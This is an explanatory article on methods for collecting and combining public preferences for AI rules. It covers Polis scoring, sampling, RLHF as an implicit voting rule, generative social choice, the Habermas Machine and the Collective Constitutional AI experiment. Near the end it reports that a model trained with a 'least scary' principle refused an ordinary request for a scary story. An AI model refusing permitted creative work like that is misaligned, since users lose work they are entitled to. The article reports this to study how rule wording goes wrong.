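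Small and colleagues count passes in the total when they estimate how likely a group is to agree, so each pass lowers the estimate. According to The Computational Democracy Project's *Areas of uncertainty*, Polis reports also have a section of that name, which lists statements that more than 30 percent of viewers passed on. Both methods are more cautious than treating a pass as consent, but neither shows why people passed. Separate buttons for "no opinion", "it depends" and "I don't understand" would show the reason.

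Polis assumes agreement in one case, when it records authors as agreeing with the statements they submit. Gelauff predicted authors' views from their other votes and found that in 18.5 percent of the cases he could score, the author would probably have disagreed. Some people seem to submit a statement to see what others think of it.

### What each method preserves

| Method | What it preserves | What it leaves out |
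|---|---|---|
| Votes on statements | How many people accept each one | How much they care, and what they would give up |
| Rankings or paired choices | Which option each person prefers | Whether even the favourite is acceptable |
| Ratings or voting tokens | How strongly people feel | Whether two people mean the same thing by "8 out of 10" |
| Interviews | Reasons, conditions and options nobody had listed | How common each view is, unless the sample is large and well drawn |
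| Deliberation | Views after people have heard one another | Views beforehand, unless a survey recorded them |

Rankings can make people look more alike than they are. Two painters may rank three options in the same order: companies ask before copying their work, pay without asking, or copy it freely. If one painter would accept only the first option and the other would accept all three, their rankings don't show the difference that matters most to a company about to copy their work.

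OpenAI funded trials of many of these methods in 2023, when it gave $100,000 grants to ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to test democratic ways of setting rules for AI. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) describes what they learned. One team, Inclusive.AI, let people spread voting tokens over many statements to show how much each mattered to them. Another, Collective Dialogues, found in every session a small group who thought it was always wrong for AI assistants to refuse certain questions. Majority voting produced rules these people strongly opposed, and reporting only the winning percentage would leave out how strongly they objected.

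The same team reported that all its guidelines from American participants, including one on vaccine information, had over 72 percent support among Democrats, Independents and Republicans alike. Because the team designed its process to find proposals that opposing groups would both support, this result shows that such proposals exist, but not that Americans mostly agree about vaccine information.

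Most teams struggled to recruit people without good access to digital technology. Some found that participants recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and that this optimism was associated with more support for how models behave. Including more countries didn't fully solve the problem. The Rappler team held discussions in the Philippines, but speech recognition software transcribed Tagalog, Binisaya and Hiligaynon poorly, so speakers of those languages could take part and still have their words recorded wrongly. The Ubuntu-AI team paid African creatives for contributing information about their designs, which gives people a reason to take part even if they have no interest in AI policy.

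### Opinions that change from day to day

Many of the grant teams also saw public opinion change often, sometimes from one day to the next. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) measured such changes in individuals in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*. They asked 30 people in one study and 82 in another which of two patients should get a kidney, and repeated some pairs in up to ten sessions over two weeks. People departed from their own usual answer about 10 to 18 percent of the time on pairs that divided the participants, but almost never on pairs where nearly everyone agreed. Answers changed more often when people found the choice difficult.

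This kind of wavering tends to make a group look more divided than it is. If 70 of 100 people usually favour a rule, and each person gives the unusual answer 12 percent of the time, a single survey would find about 65 in favour (70 × 0.88 + 30 × 0.12). But it would misreport the usual view of about 12 people, which matters if a model will learn each person's preferences. Repeating a few questions a week later would show how much of the apparent disagreement comes from people changing their own answers.

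### Does discussion persuade people or pressure them?

People may agree more after a discussion because they heard good reasons or because they felt outnumbered. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) studied two large online deliberations that Stanford researchers ran with Meta. Participants read balanced briefings, talked in small groups and questioned experts, while a randomly assigned control group only answered the survey twice.

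| Event | Participants who deliberated | Questions | Disagreement rose after deliberation | Disagreement rose in control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, on the metaverse | 6,342 | 71 | 28 (39%) | 2 (3%) |
| 2023, on generative AI | 1,529 | 44 | 4 (9%) | 1 (2%) |

Disagreement, measured as the variance of answers on a scale from 0 to 10, fell on most questions. It also fell on nearly all of them in the control groups, so answering a survey twice is enough to bring opinions slightly closer. In 2022 the typical fall was smaller among people who deliberated (4.0 percent) than among those who didn't (6.8 percent). Without a control group, the organisers could have credited the discussion with a convergence that would have happened anyway.

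Goyal and colleagues also checked whether people kept their order, from the strongest supporter of a proposal to the strongest opponent. If everyone just drifts towards the average, the order stays the same. The order changed more among people who deliberated than in the control group on 97 percent of questions in 2022 and 93 percent in 2023, which they take as a sign that people really reconsidered. But group pressure could also change the order, because the researchers compared people across all the groups together. If each small group gave in to its own majority, some groups would move up the order and others down.

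The researchers used GPT-4 models to score transcripts from a third event, which had 617 participants in the United States. The models rated how far each remark supported a proposal, from 0 to 2, and how well the speaker justified it. When the average support in a group's remarks was one point higher, the group's opinion afterwards moved about 1.6 points further towards the proposal on the scale from 0 to 10. This link was stronger where speakers justified their remarks better, and weaker but still present among people who said nothing on the topic. New arguments made no clear difference.

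The role of justification supports the explanation that people respond to reasons. But the model scored justification by whether a remark included examples or anecdotes, and a vivid story can persuade without being a good reason. Silent members may also be conforming to the group. The event had no control group, and supportive remarks may partly reflect opinions the briefings had already changed. Wider research doesn't settle the question either. Goyal and colleagues cite a review of 80 papers that split about evenly between finding more polarization after deliberation and finding less.

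Organisers can reduce the pressure to agree by collecting answers privately before and after the discussion, and by not requiring a joint statement. The aim of the event matters too. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) describes a Taiwanese trial in which participants were asked to discuss the five statements that most divided an earlier Polis vote, and to work toward consensus. Participants found the combined method more convincing, but that doesn't show that it recorded their views more accurately. Polis may show people results while they are still voting, and The Computational Democracy Project's *Criticisms of the Methodology* concedes that observers reasonably ask whether Polis surveys opinion or builds consensus.

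### How many people to ask

A survey of 400 artists may be large enough to describe artists but too small to describe the sculptors among them. For a random sample of n people, of whom a share p gives a certain answer, the usual 95 percent margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

If opinion is evenly split, the margin of error is 4.9 points for all 400 respondents. If a tenth of them are sculptors, the margin for those 40 people is 15.5 points, so an even split among them would be consistent with a true share of about 35 to 65 percent. Small samples can also miss a view altogether. If 5 percent of sculptors welcome style copying, there is about a 13 percent chance (0.95^40) that none of the 40 does, which would make sculptors look unanimous.

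An ordinary random sample would need about 4,000 artists to reduce the sculptors' margin of error to 5 points. *Oversampling* requires fewer interviews. The researcher makes sculptors a larger share of the sample than they are of the population, then gives their answers less weight when calculating the overall result. With 200 sculptors and 200 other artists, the margin for sculptors falls to 6.9 points, while the margin for all artists rises only from 4.9 to about 6.3.

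This assumes that she knows what share of artists are sculptors and can sample them at random. If she finds them through a sculptors' association, her sample will also be skewed toward sculptors who choose to join one. She must also weight each group's answers by its share of all artists. Suppose sculptors are 10 percent of artists but half of her sample. If 80 percent of sculptors and 40 percent of other artists object to copying, the true overall figure is 44 percent, but the unweighted survey would give 60 percent.

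*Partial pooling* needs no extra interviews. It moves a small subgroup's result towards the overall average, and moves it further when the subgroup has fewer respondents. In a simple version, the subgroup's own result gets the weight

w = d² / (d² + s²)

and the overall average gets the rest. Here s is the standard error of the subgroup's result, about 8 points for 40 people, and d is how far subgroups typically differ from the average. Suppose 80 percent of the 40 sculptors object, against 50 percent of all artists. If subgroups typically differ by 5 points, w is about 0.28 and the estimate for sculptors falls to roughly 58 percent. If they typically differ by 20 points, w is about 0.86 and the estimate is 76 percent.

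The method assumes that sculptors are much like the other subgroups used to estimate d. This usually improves the estimates on average, but if sculptors are unusual, it pulls their estimate towards a majority view they don't share, creating some of the false agreement that the survey was meant to detect. Wu and Bodhwani accept partial pooling for small groups as long as researchers state its assumptions. A careful report would give the raw 80 percent, the number of sculptors it is based on and the pooled estimate side by side.

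## Combining divided preferences into a training target

A survey report can show divided answers separately, but preference training has to combine them into one target. Developers often do this without deliberately choosing a method. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes loss functions, the formulas minimised in training, as implicit voting rules. When a group is divided, different rules can produce different winners from the same answers.

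### How averaging turns 60 percent into 98

In the earlier example, where 60 of 100 annotators preferred an answer condemning style copying (A) to one defending it (B), the reward model learned to score A higher than B by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Anyone can convert that gap back into a 60–40 split, so the minority's preference is still recorded at this point. It is lost in the next step, when developers train the language model to earn high rewards.

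Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward for moving away from the starting model. If λ is the weight of that penalty and training runs to its optimum, then

odds of A over B after training = odds before training × e^(gap / λ)

With equal starting odds and a λ of 0.1, the odds become 1.5^10, or about 58 to 1, so the model gives answer A about 98 percent of the time. With a λ of 0.05, it would give A more than 99.9 percent of the time. Only a λ of 1 would reproduce the 60–40 split, and λ is not set according to the size of the minority. With a λ of 0.1, even a model that initially chose A one time in ten would end up choosing it about 86 percent of the time.

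When there are more than two answers and annotators compare randomly chosen pairs, the reward model still follows a known voting rule. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that it ranks answers by their Borda count, the average share of comparisons that an answer wins against the others. The Borda count gives annotators a reason to lie. Someone who likes A best and sees B as its main rival can help A by choosing C over B, even if they think C is terrible.

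A more serious problem is that comparisons don't record how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80 percent of the students each lose 1 point of value by reading about it, and the other 20 percent each gain 50. Mentioning the grant then adds an average of 9.2 points per student. But four in five comparisons go against it, and with a λ of 0.1 the odds against mentioning it become 4^10, or about a million to one.

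Better statistics can't fully repair this. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025), by Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, puts a size on the possible loss. Distortion is the average value that the best single policy would give people, divided by the value they get from the policy learned from comparisons. A distortion of 1 is perfect. The best worst-case result belongs to Nash learning, which trains a model so that people wouldn't, on balance, prefer any other mix of answers to its own. Its distortion in the worst case approaches

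(β / 2) × (e^β + 1) / (e^β − 1)

where β measures how reliably people choose the answer they value more. At a β of 5, someone picks an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 more than 99 percent of the time, and the formula gives about 2.5. People could therefore receive as little as 40 percent of the value available. Standard RLHF does worse than this, and exponentially worse when the model has to stay close to its starting point. These are worst cases, so they don't show how much value an ordinary chatbot loses.

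### Detecting disagreement in the reward model

Distributional preference learning is a way to notice hidden disagreement before optimisation removes it. The reward model gives each answer a range of scores instead of a single number. In the simpler of two versions that Siththaranjan and colleagues tested, each answer has a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the chance that a person prefers A to B is

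Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. One pair of answers isn't enough to fit this model. A 60–40 split is compatible with a gap of 0.1 and standard deviations of about 0.28, or with a gap of 1 and standard deviations of about 2.8. Comparisons across many answers show which ones have an unusually wide spread.

For a whole dataset, the researchers calculated the share of variation in scores that the answers themselves explain:

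r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average of σ²)

A test of this used a public dataset in which some annotators had picked the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. The model had an r² of 0.89 when trained on the helpfulness judgments alone and 0.77 when trained on the harmlessness judgments alone. When it was trained on the mixture, its r² fell to 0.53, although its training data did not identify the two standards.

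No fixed value of r² signals a divided group. In the second version of the method, the harmlessness data alone scored 0.53 and the mixture 0.41, so the same number corresponded to a single standard in one version and a mixture in the other. The method also counts an annotator's wavering as spread, and it can't show who disagrees with whom. It is best used to find answers that people should look at more closely.

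Developers can also use the spread by scoring each answer at the bottom of its range. The researchers tested this on jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into giving harmful answers. A standard reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful answer higher in 25 percent of cases. The second version of the new method did worse when it used average scores, at 32 percent, but better when it used the bottom of the range, at 13 percent.

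### Group-aware consensus

Polis ranks statements by whether different opinion groups accept them, so it first has to find the groups. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software starts from a table of votes, with a row for each participant and a column for each statement, and fills in the missing votes. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which participants differ most, then places everyone on a two-dimensional map. K-means clustering divides the people on the map into k groups by assigning each person to the nearest group centre, moving each centre to the middle of its members, and repeating until nothing changes.

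The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains the score that follows. If A_g is the number of agree votes in group g and N_g the number of all its votes, the chance that a random member agrees is about

p_g = (A_g + 1) / (N_g + 2)

The added 1 and 2 set the estimate to one half when nobody has voted. A statement's score is the product p_1 × p_2 × … × p_k.

Multiplying protects small groups that the clustering has found. Suppose that all 1,000 people in one group agree with a statement and all 20 in another disagree. The statement has 98 percent support overall but scores about 0.05. Another statement with 75 percent support in each group scores about 0.55.

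The score protects a minority much less when it is *inside* a cluster. Suppose one cluster has 100 people, including 10 artists who all object to a statement about style copying while the other 90 agree. A second cluster of 100 agrees unanimously. The score is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, or 0.88 with the small correction for missing votes, so the statement looks like a consensus even though every artist objects to it. The artists vote like the rest of their cluster on everything else, so the map groups them together. If the software had made them a third cluster, the same votes would have given a corrected score of about 0.08.

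Scores also fall as the number of groups increases. If 80 percent of every group supports a statement, it scores 0.64 with two groups, 0.51 with three and 0.33 with five. A fixed cut-off, such as the one Anthropic used when it drew principles for a constitution from public votes, is therefore stricter when there are more groups. Taking the k-th root of the product, where k is the number of groups, would remove this effect, and the statement would score 0.8 in each case.

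Blair and colleagues point out another odd result of ignoring the size of the groups. Suppose one group has 70 people, another has 30, and 60 of the 100 approve a statement. If 60 percent of each group approves, the score is 0.36. If all 30 of the smaller group approve but only 30 of the larger one do, the score rises to 0.43, even though most of the larger group no longer approves. Remesh, another platform for large discussions, scores a statement by its lowest approval rate in any group, which correctly favours the even split (0.60 against 0.43).

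Their main objection is to relying on a single division into groups. To score a statement, they propose splitting participants by their votes on each statement in turn, checking how well the scored statement does on both sides of every split, and averaging the results. In their experiments, these scores were much less sensitive to missing votes than Polis's. The method could help the ten artists if another statement, such as "I earn my living from art", separates them from their neighbours. But that would be one split among perhaps fifty, so the average might barely move. Someone who already knows that a decision affects artists would do better to calculate the artists' approval rate directly.

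### Rules that favour the worst-off

Averaging and looking only at the unhappiest person are two ends of one scale. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, used a standard formula from welfare economics for it:

W = [(u_1^(1−α) + … + u_n^(1−α)) / n]^(1 / (1−α))

Here u_i is how much person i likes an option, and α sets how much inequality matters. At α = 0, the formula gives the ordinary average. As α approaches 1, it becomes the geometric mean, which is closely related to the Polis product. As α grows without limit, only the lowest rating counts.

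The choice of α can decide the outcome. The table shows invented ratings that 100 artists give, from 0 to 10, to three policies for handling requests to imitate a living artist.

| Policy | 60 who object to copying | 25 who want payment | 15 who welcome copying | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse every request | 10 | 2 | 0 | 6.50 | 0 |
| Allow if the artist has agreed | 7 | 6 | 5 | 6.45 | 5 |
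| Allow every request | 0 | 3 | 10 | 2.25 | 0 |

Refusing everything has an average rating 0.05 points higher than asking the artist, but its lowest rating is 5 points lower. Most people who saw the table would probably choose asking the artist, because its average is almost as high and no group hates it.

But under the worst-off rule, a fourth policy that everyone rates 5.1 would beat the second policy because the 15 artists who welcome copying would gain a tenth of a point. The other 85 would all be worse off. The rule is also easy to manipulate, since a single objector can remove the second policy's advantage by reporting a rating of 0 instead of 7. Applying the rule to group averages makes this harder, but averages hide a minority within a group, just as the Polis cluster hid the ten artists.

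### Several statements instead of one

If nobody has to make a decision, there may be no need to choose a winner. Generative social choice uses a language model to write a short list of statements, called a slate, that represents the different parts of a group. *Generative Social Choice* (2023), by Fish and colleagues, defines a fair slate. With n people and k statements, each statement should represent about n/k people. A slate is unfair if at least n/k people would all rate the same alternative statement at or above a certain level, but each rates their assigned statement below that level.

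If the 100 artists are represented by a slate of five statements, a bloc needs 20 members to be guaranteed a statement it likes. The 60 objectors and the 25 who want payment meet that threshold, but the 15 who welcome copying do not. With seven statements, the threshold falls to just over 14, so the 15 qualify too. Whoever sets the length of the slate therefore decides how small a minority can be and still be guaranteed a statement.

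One way to build such a slate is to choose the statement with the highest 20th-highest rating, assign it to the 20 people who rate it highest, remove those people and repeat with the rest. If any 20 people would all rate some statement at least 6, this method gives at least one of them a statement they rate at least 6. Just before the first of those 20 is removed, all of them are still available, so at least one statement has a 20th-highest rating of 6 or more. The statement chosen in that round must therefore be rated at least 6 by everyone assigned to it, including that first person.

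The proof assumes that the model can find the best statement for any set of people and accurately predict how much each person would like it. *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (2025) shows that if predicted ratings can be wrong by up to β and the model's statements can fall short of the best by up to δ, no algorithm can guarantee a shortfall smaller than 2β + δ. On a seven-point scale, errors of half a point each would add up to 1.5 points, often the difference between agreeing and being neutral. Simulated respondents capture differences between individuals poorly, so it is safer to have real people rate the statements.

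*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) found that generative social choice was the only method at the time with provable guarantees of representation. It also avoids false consensus more directly than other rules for combining preferences, because its output reflects the group's divisions. However, it can't settle a yes-or-no decision, such as whether an agent should include a painting.

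### Models that draft a common statement

Other researchers have tried to get a model to write one statement that everyone in a group can accept. Bakker and colleagues at DeepMind put 3,211 people in the United Kingdom into groups of four or five. Each person wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower speed limits. A 70-billion-parameter language model drafted 16 statements from these opinions. A reward model then predicted how much each member would agree with each draft, and a welfare function combined the predictions to select one.

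More than 70 percent of the time, people preferred these statements to those of models that had only been prompted. On questions that had divided a group, at least one statement won everyone's agreement in 41 percent of rounds. The statements also reflected the particular people in the group. When the researchers secretly left one or two members' opinions out of a draft, those members agreed with the result about half a point less on a seven-point scale, but rated its quality about the same.

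Changing the welfare function made no reliable difference, even to the least satisfied member. The 16 drafts may have been too similar for the choice of function to matter. If none of them contains what the minority wants, no welfare function can select a draft that does.

One of the paper's examples shows how a model can produce a false consensus. Of three people asked about speed limits, one wanted them lower to reduce pollution and deaths, one wanted them lower in built-up areas, and one thought the limits were mostly fine. The model wrote a statement beginning "We believe", which said that "speed limits are currently appropriate" and that people needed more education about fuel and pollution. The statement kept the first person's reasons but dropped the call for lower limits. Bakker and colleagues warn that someone could present such a statement as unanimous.

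Two years later, many of the same researchers built the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, mostly in groups of five. The system replaced ratings with a simulated election, in which the reward model predicts how each member would rank the drafts and the Schulze method, a form of ranked voting, picks the winner. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains that combining ratings assumes strength of feeling can be compared between people, and may reward those who exaggerate.

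The members then rank several of these winners themselves and write critiques of the top-ranked one. The model uses the critiques to draft new statements, and the members vote again.

Participants preferred the machine's statement to one by a human mediator 56 percent of the time. The mediators were trained and had a cash incentive, but they weren't professionals. Outside raters thought the machine's statements captured the majority's view better than the mediators' statements did, but found no clear difference in whether the two included the minority's view.

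The critiques increased the influence of minority opinions on the group statement. On average, the minority made up 29 percent of a divided group, and its opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statement, measured by comparing the meaning of the texts. After the critiques, that weight rose to 0.36. People also preferred the revised statement about two thirds of the time, so the revisions didn't simply gain one side's support by losing the other's.

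People's own opinions also converged. The gap between the shares on each side of a question grew by about 8 percentage points, and in the first set of groups, the proportion with everyone on the same side rose from 23 to 39 percent. Opinion moved more often towards the larger side, with the majority growing in 29 to 32 percent of rounds and the minority in 20 to 26 percent. People who only read one another's opinions didn't converge.

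That convergence is easy to overstate. In 60 percent of rounds, participants said their view hadn't changed. When they had to choose the text that best expressed their current view, they picked their original opinion a third of the time. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that people may endorse a statement because the process was fair, without agreeing with all of it. A group's approval of a text is therefore not good evidence that each member believes it.

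### Later criticism of the Habermas Machine

The finding about minority weight is an average, so it doesn't protect the minority in any particular group. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, argue that the Schulze method is unsuited to finding common ground because it lets even a slight majority override everyone else. They also criticise one of its supposed strengths, that near-identical drafts don't split the vote. If a model writes 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority, the Schulze method selects the insult if a slight majority prefers it.

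Their alternative gives every coalition veto power in proportion to its size. For example, a statement is ruled out if 30 percent of people all prefer more than 70 percent of the possible statements to it. A simple procedure usually finds a statement that no coalition would veto. It draws many statements from the model, picks a person at random, deletes that person's least favourite, and repeats with new people until one statement is left. The number of statements needed depends on how precise the guarantee must be, not on the size of the population. In tests on preferences simulated by ChatGPT, the Schulze method sometimes chose statements that a large coalition would have vetoed.

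If the model rarely writes anything the minority likes, the minority can't use its veto, since it can't point to a large enough set of better options. This is a practical concern because models' answers are often narrow, as the five-country survey of chatbot users found.

Other critics question whether deliberation should aim for consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that Habermas did not think deliberation should be organised around reaching it. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, would rather measure "meta-consensus", a shared understanding of which considerations support which policies. Two people can share that understanding and still want opposite policies. Flechtner also ran 1,980 discussions among groups of five AI agents. The groups began with about a third of the diversity of human assemblies. That is a good reason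 not to replace human participants with models, but the study didn't test the Habermas Machine, which worked from people's opinions.

Nobody knows whether the method works for large groups. Tessler and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that seeking the approval of thousands of people might produce short, bland statements. They suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the tables' statements in two further stages. A view held by one person in ten would have only one supporter at a typical table. If the tables' statements leave it out, the later stages cannot restore it. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites a study in which models' summaries systematically underrepresented minority views and changed with the order of the contributions, and these flaws make such losses more likely.

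### One rule, several defaults or individual choice

Some of these problems arise only because everyone must get the same answer. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives an example. Half of a chatbot's users value only the first of two answers, and half value only the second. Any single policy, including a random mixture, gives them an average value of 1/2. Giving each half its preferred answer raises the average to 1.

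One training method combines the preferences of groups named in advance, which may overlap, and needs only one comparison from each user. In a test based on people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group received about 93 percent of the value that its own best single policy would have given it (a distortion of 1.08), compared with 78 percent (a distortion of 1.28) when everyone got the same policy from Nash learning.

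Using group membership to predict preferences works well if a group's members like similar things. Brodkey and colleagues proved that if membership reveals nothing about what people want, using it doesn't improve the worst case. Labels such as age and gender often predict little about opinions, so a default based on them may just be a stereotype, and asking the user is usually better.

A user can only choose for herself, though. A setting that allows style copying would satisfy the users who want it, but it would also decide for the artists. The choice to allow copying of an artist's style belongs to that artist, and a system could record who has agreed. It would still need a rule for artists who haven't answered. A single rule is also unavoidable for a law or for something shared, like the Google Books index.

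| Situation | Reasonable method | What to publish with the result |
|---|---|---|
| Each affected person can decide separately | Individual choice, with a default for people who haven't answered | How many chose each option and how many never answered |
| The answer affects only the user | Several defaults that users can change | How the system assigns them |
| One outcome for everyone, with small and similar stakes | The average of people's ratings | How opinion was split |
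| One outcome for everyone, with serious harm to a few | A worst-off rule or a proportional veto | Who would be harmed, and what protecting them costs others |
| A description of what a group thinks | A slate of statements | The share of people behind each one |
| A text that a group must issue together | A drafted statement, with critiques and a real vote | The final vote and the remaining objections |

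When it isn't clear which row applies, developers can run several rules on the same answers. If they all produce the same result, the choice of rule hardly matters. If they don't, as with the 100 artists, someone has to decide whether gaining 0.05 points on average is worth more than sparing 15 people an outcome they rate at zero. Whoever makes that value judgment should disclose it instead of presenting the result as what artists want.

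## What the collective constitution experiments found

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that develops ways for the public to influence AI, asked about 1,000 Americans to write rules for a chatbot and then trained a model on the result. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), who described the experiment in *Collective Constitutional AI*, knew of no earlier language model fine-tuned on principles from the public. OpenAI and others have since tried different methods. Researchers reported broad agreement in most of these experiments. Some of that agreement was real, but the designs also removed disagreement.

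### From 1,127 statements to 75 principles

A survey company recruited 1,002 adults to match the American population by age, gender, income and geography. Participants also had to have discussed generative AI or ChatGPT with friends or family in the last month and read news articles about it in the last four months. The researchers added this filter because, without it, pilot participants had submitted confused, off-topic statements. They assumed it would not bias the sample much, since 58 percent of Americans knew of ChatGPT by March 2023. But knowing of ChatGPT is a much weaker requirement than having recently read about and discussed it. The experiment therefore can't show whether people with little interest in AI would have agreed with the participants.

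Participants voted on statements in Polis and could add their own after voting on 30. The researchers supplied 21 seed statements, and participants added 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes. Moderation then removed about three quarters of the statements, leaving 275, compared with a rejection rate of about 45 percent in the Polis conversations that Gelauff examined.

Most of the reasons for rejecting a statement were unrelated to the opinion in it. Many statements were duplicates or nonsense, and others asked for something a constitution couldn't deliver, such as "The AI should report illegal activity". Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), a blog post about the project, says that the Collective Intelligence Project did all the moderating and that "reasonable people can disagree with our decisions" about moderation.

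The researchers then scored each statement for group-aware consensus. The software had found two opinion groups, so the score was the estimated chance of agreement in one group multiplied by the chance in the other. Scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.96, with a median of 0.70, and the researchers kept statements that scored at least 0.723. A statement could pass with about 85 percent support in each group (0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.72), or with unanimous support in one and about 72 percent in the other.

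That is a demanding standard, but it came from matching the length of Anthropic's own constitution, not from deciding how much agreement to require. The researchers counted 95 distinct ideas in that document and took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95. If Anthropic's document had been longer, they would have included more disputed statements. Huang and colleagues mention the alternative of keeping every statement and using its score to determine how often it was used in training. Weakly supported rules would then have had some influence instead of none.

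Finally, the researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as 75 principles in the form of instructions, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful." A statement that had barely passed now had the same standing as one that nearly everybody supported. Anthropic was unsure about removing duplicates, because keeping them would in some sense have preserved majority opinions better.

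### The disagreement about liberty and the common good

Two of the statements that failed contradicted each other. One would have had the AI put the common good above individual preferences and rights, and the other would have had it put personal responsibility and individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither had enough support in both opinion groups.

Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* includes one principle about encouraging the common good and another about respecting human autonomy. Participants largely accepted both values, although some may have understood autonomy as freedom from control by AI. They disagreed about which value should come first. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left trade-offs between principles to the model. When a request forces a choice between these two values, the model has to make it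 without any information in the constitution about the public's disagreement.

Both of these statements were among the researchers' own 21 seeds. The researchers had tagged eight of the seeds as potentially controversial, including ones on free speech, marginalised communities, historical injustices and democracy. The process removed nearly all of these eight subjects. Only the seed about conspiracy theories has a clear counterpart in the finished constitution, compared with at least nine of the other 13 seeds.

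The researchers thought the seed statements probably hadn't changed the result much, because participants added so many of their own. About ten of the 75 principles resemble a seed statement, which is more than the researchers' reasoning would suggest. But participants would probably have proposed some of these anyway, such as the rule against racist and sexist remarks.

### The polarisation index

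Huang and colleagues also measured how evenly participants split on each statement:

polarisation index = 1 − |agree votes / all votes − disagree votes / all votes|

The index is 0 if everyone agrees or everyone disagrees, and 1 if the two sides are equal. Passes make a statement look more divisive than it is, so the researchers also calculated an adjusted index by multiplying the first by the share of votes that were not passes. The table shows both indexes for hypothetical votes.

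| Agree | Disagree | Pass | Index | Adjusted index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 5 | 15 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 90 | 10 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 90 | 0.90 | 0.09 |

The median was 0.25, or 0.23 after the adjustment. A median of 0.25 means that the larger side led by 75 percentage points on a typical statement. Participants agreed about most of what they voted on, and the cut-off didn't cause this result, because the index also covered statements that failed it.

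The index can't show who disagreed, though. The ten people who disagree in the second row of the table might be scattered individuals or all the artists in the sample. The index is 0.20 either way, which is below the experiment's median.

The median also depends on what people chose to write about. The statements included 13 similar ones about accuracy and honesty and ten about bias and objectivity, and the researchers later merged many of these. Each additional statement that AI should tell the truth lowers the median without changing how divided people are over liberty and the common good.

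### How much common ground there was

Huang and colleagues concluded that public participation in AI could "transcend partisan divides". Their experiment didn't test this, because they had not balanced the sample by political party and chose not to break down the votes by any demographic group, partly to protect privacy and partly to avoid claiming to speak for particular groups. It is therefore unknown whether the two opinion groups were related to party.

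A later project offers more direct evidence. *Democracy and AI*, the Collective Intelligence Project's review of its work in 2025, describes a process in which about 1,000 liberals, moderates and conservatives defined political bias in AI systems. They produced 107 criteria for judging bias, with over 70 percent consensus across the political groups. Americans who disagree about politics may therefore agree fairly well on how a chatbot should discuss it. That agreement wouldn't extend to every question about AI. In the organisation's international surveys, 58 percent of participants agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their local elected representatives, so a rule based on either answer would go against many people's views.

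Abstract wording accounts for part of the agreement in the 2023 experiment. Some of the public principles are instructions to choose the response that has "the most good qualities" or is "most acceptable" or "most worthwhile", and people with opposite values can support all of these.

Even a rule that seems clear can hide a disagreement. Participants agreed that an AI should not be scary, and "Choose the response that is least scary" became a principle. When the researchers later asked for a very scary story about death, the trained model declined, while the baseline model, which had no such principle, wrote one. Many people who voted for the rule were probably thinking of a chatbot that frightens or threatens its users. They might have been happy for it to write a horror story on request, but nobody asked them. Huang and colleagues recognise the general problem and suggest that future projects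 show participants examples of model behaviour and have them judge particular cases.

The agreement had some substance, however. Only about half of the ideas in the public constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's. Participants put more emphasis than Anthropic on balanced information and on making AI accessible to people with disabilities, and a different public might have cared less about either.

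### How the public constitution changed the model

The researchers trained two small models that differed only in their constitution. One followed the public's principles and the other, the baseline, followed Anthropic's. The two models scored nearly the same on tests of general knowledge (72.3 and 72.4 percent) and mathematics (85.6 and 85.2 percent). People who chatted with both found them about equally helpful and the baseline slightly more harmless.

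The public model had lower bias scores in all nine categories of a social bias test, including disability, religion and race. The test measures whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question doesn't give enough information to answer it. Anthropic described this difference as small, and as the only clear one between the models in its tests. It also said that using the same prompts to train both models was "likely a mistake", because some of the public's principles may have been irrelevant to those prompts. A public constitution may therefore be able to change a model more than this experiment showed.

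Another test compared the models' answers to opinion polls with those of Americans from very conservative to very liberal. The public model, which was trained on rules from the public, matched every political group less closely than the baseline did, by 2 to 3 percentage points.

Huang and colleagues think this happened because the public's principles stress impartiality, which made the model decline to give an opinion more often. If they are right, the model was doing what people had asked. Someone who wants an impartial chatbot doesn't need it to share her views on taxation. But the result shows that public input into a constitution won't by itself produce distributional pluralism, in which a model's answers match how common each view is. Public input also didn't correct an existing imbalance, since both models matched liberals better than conservatives.

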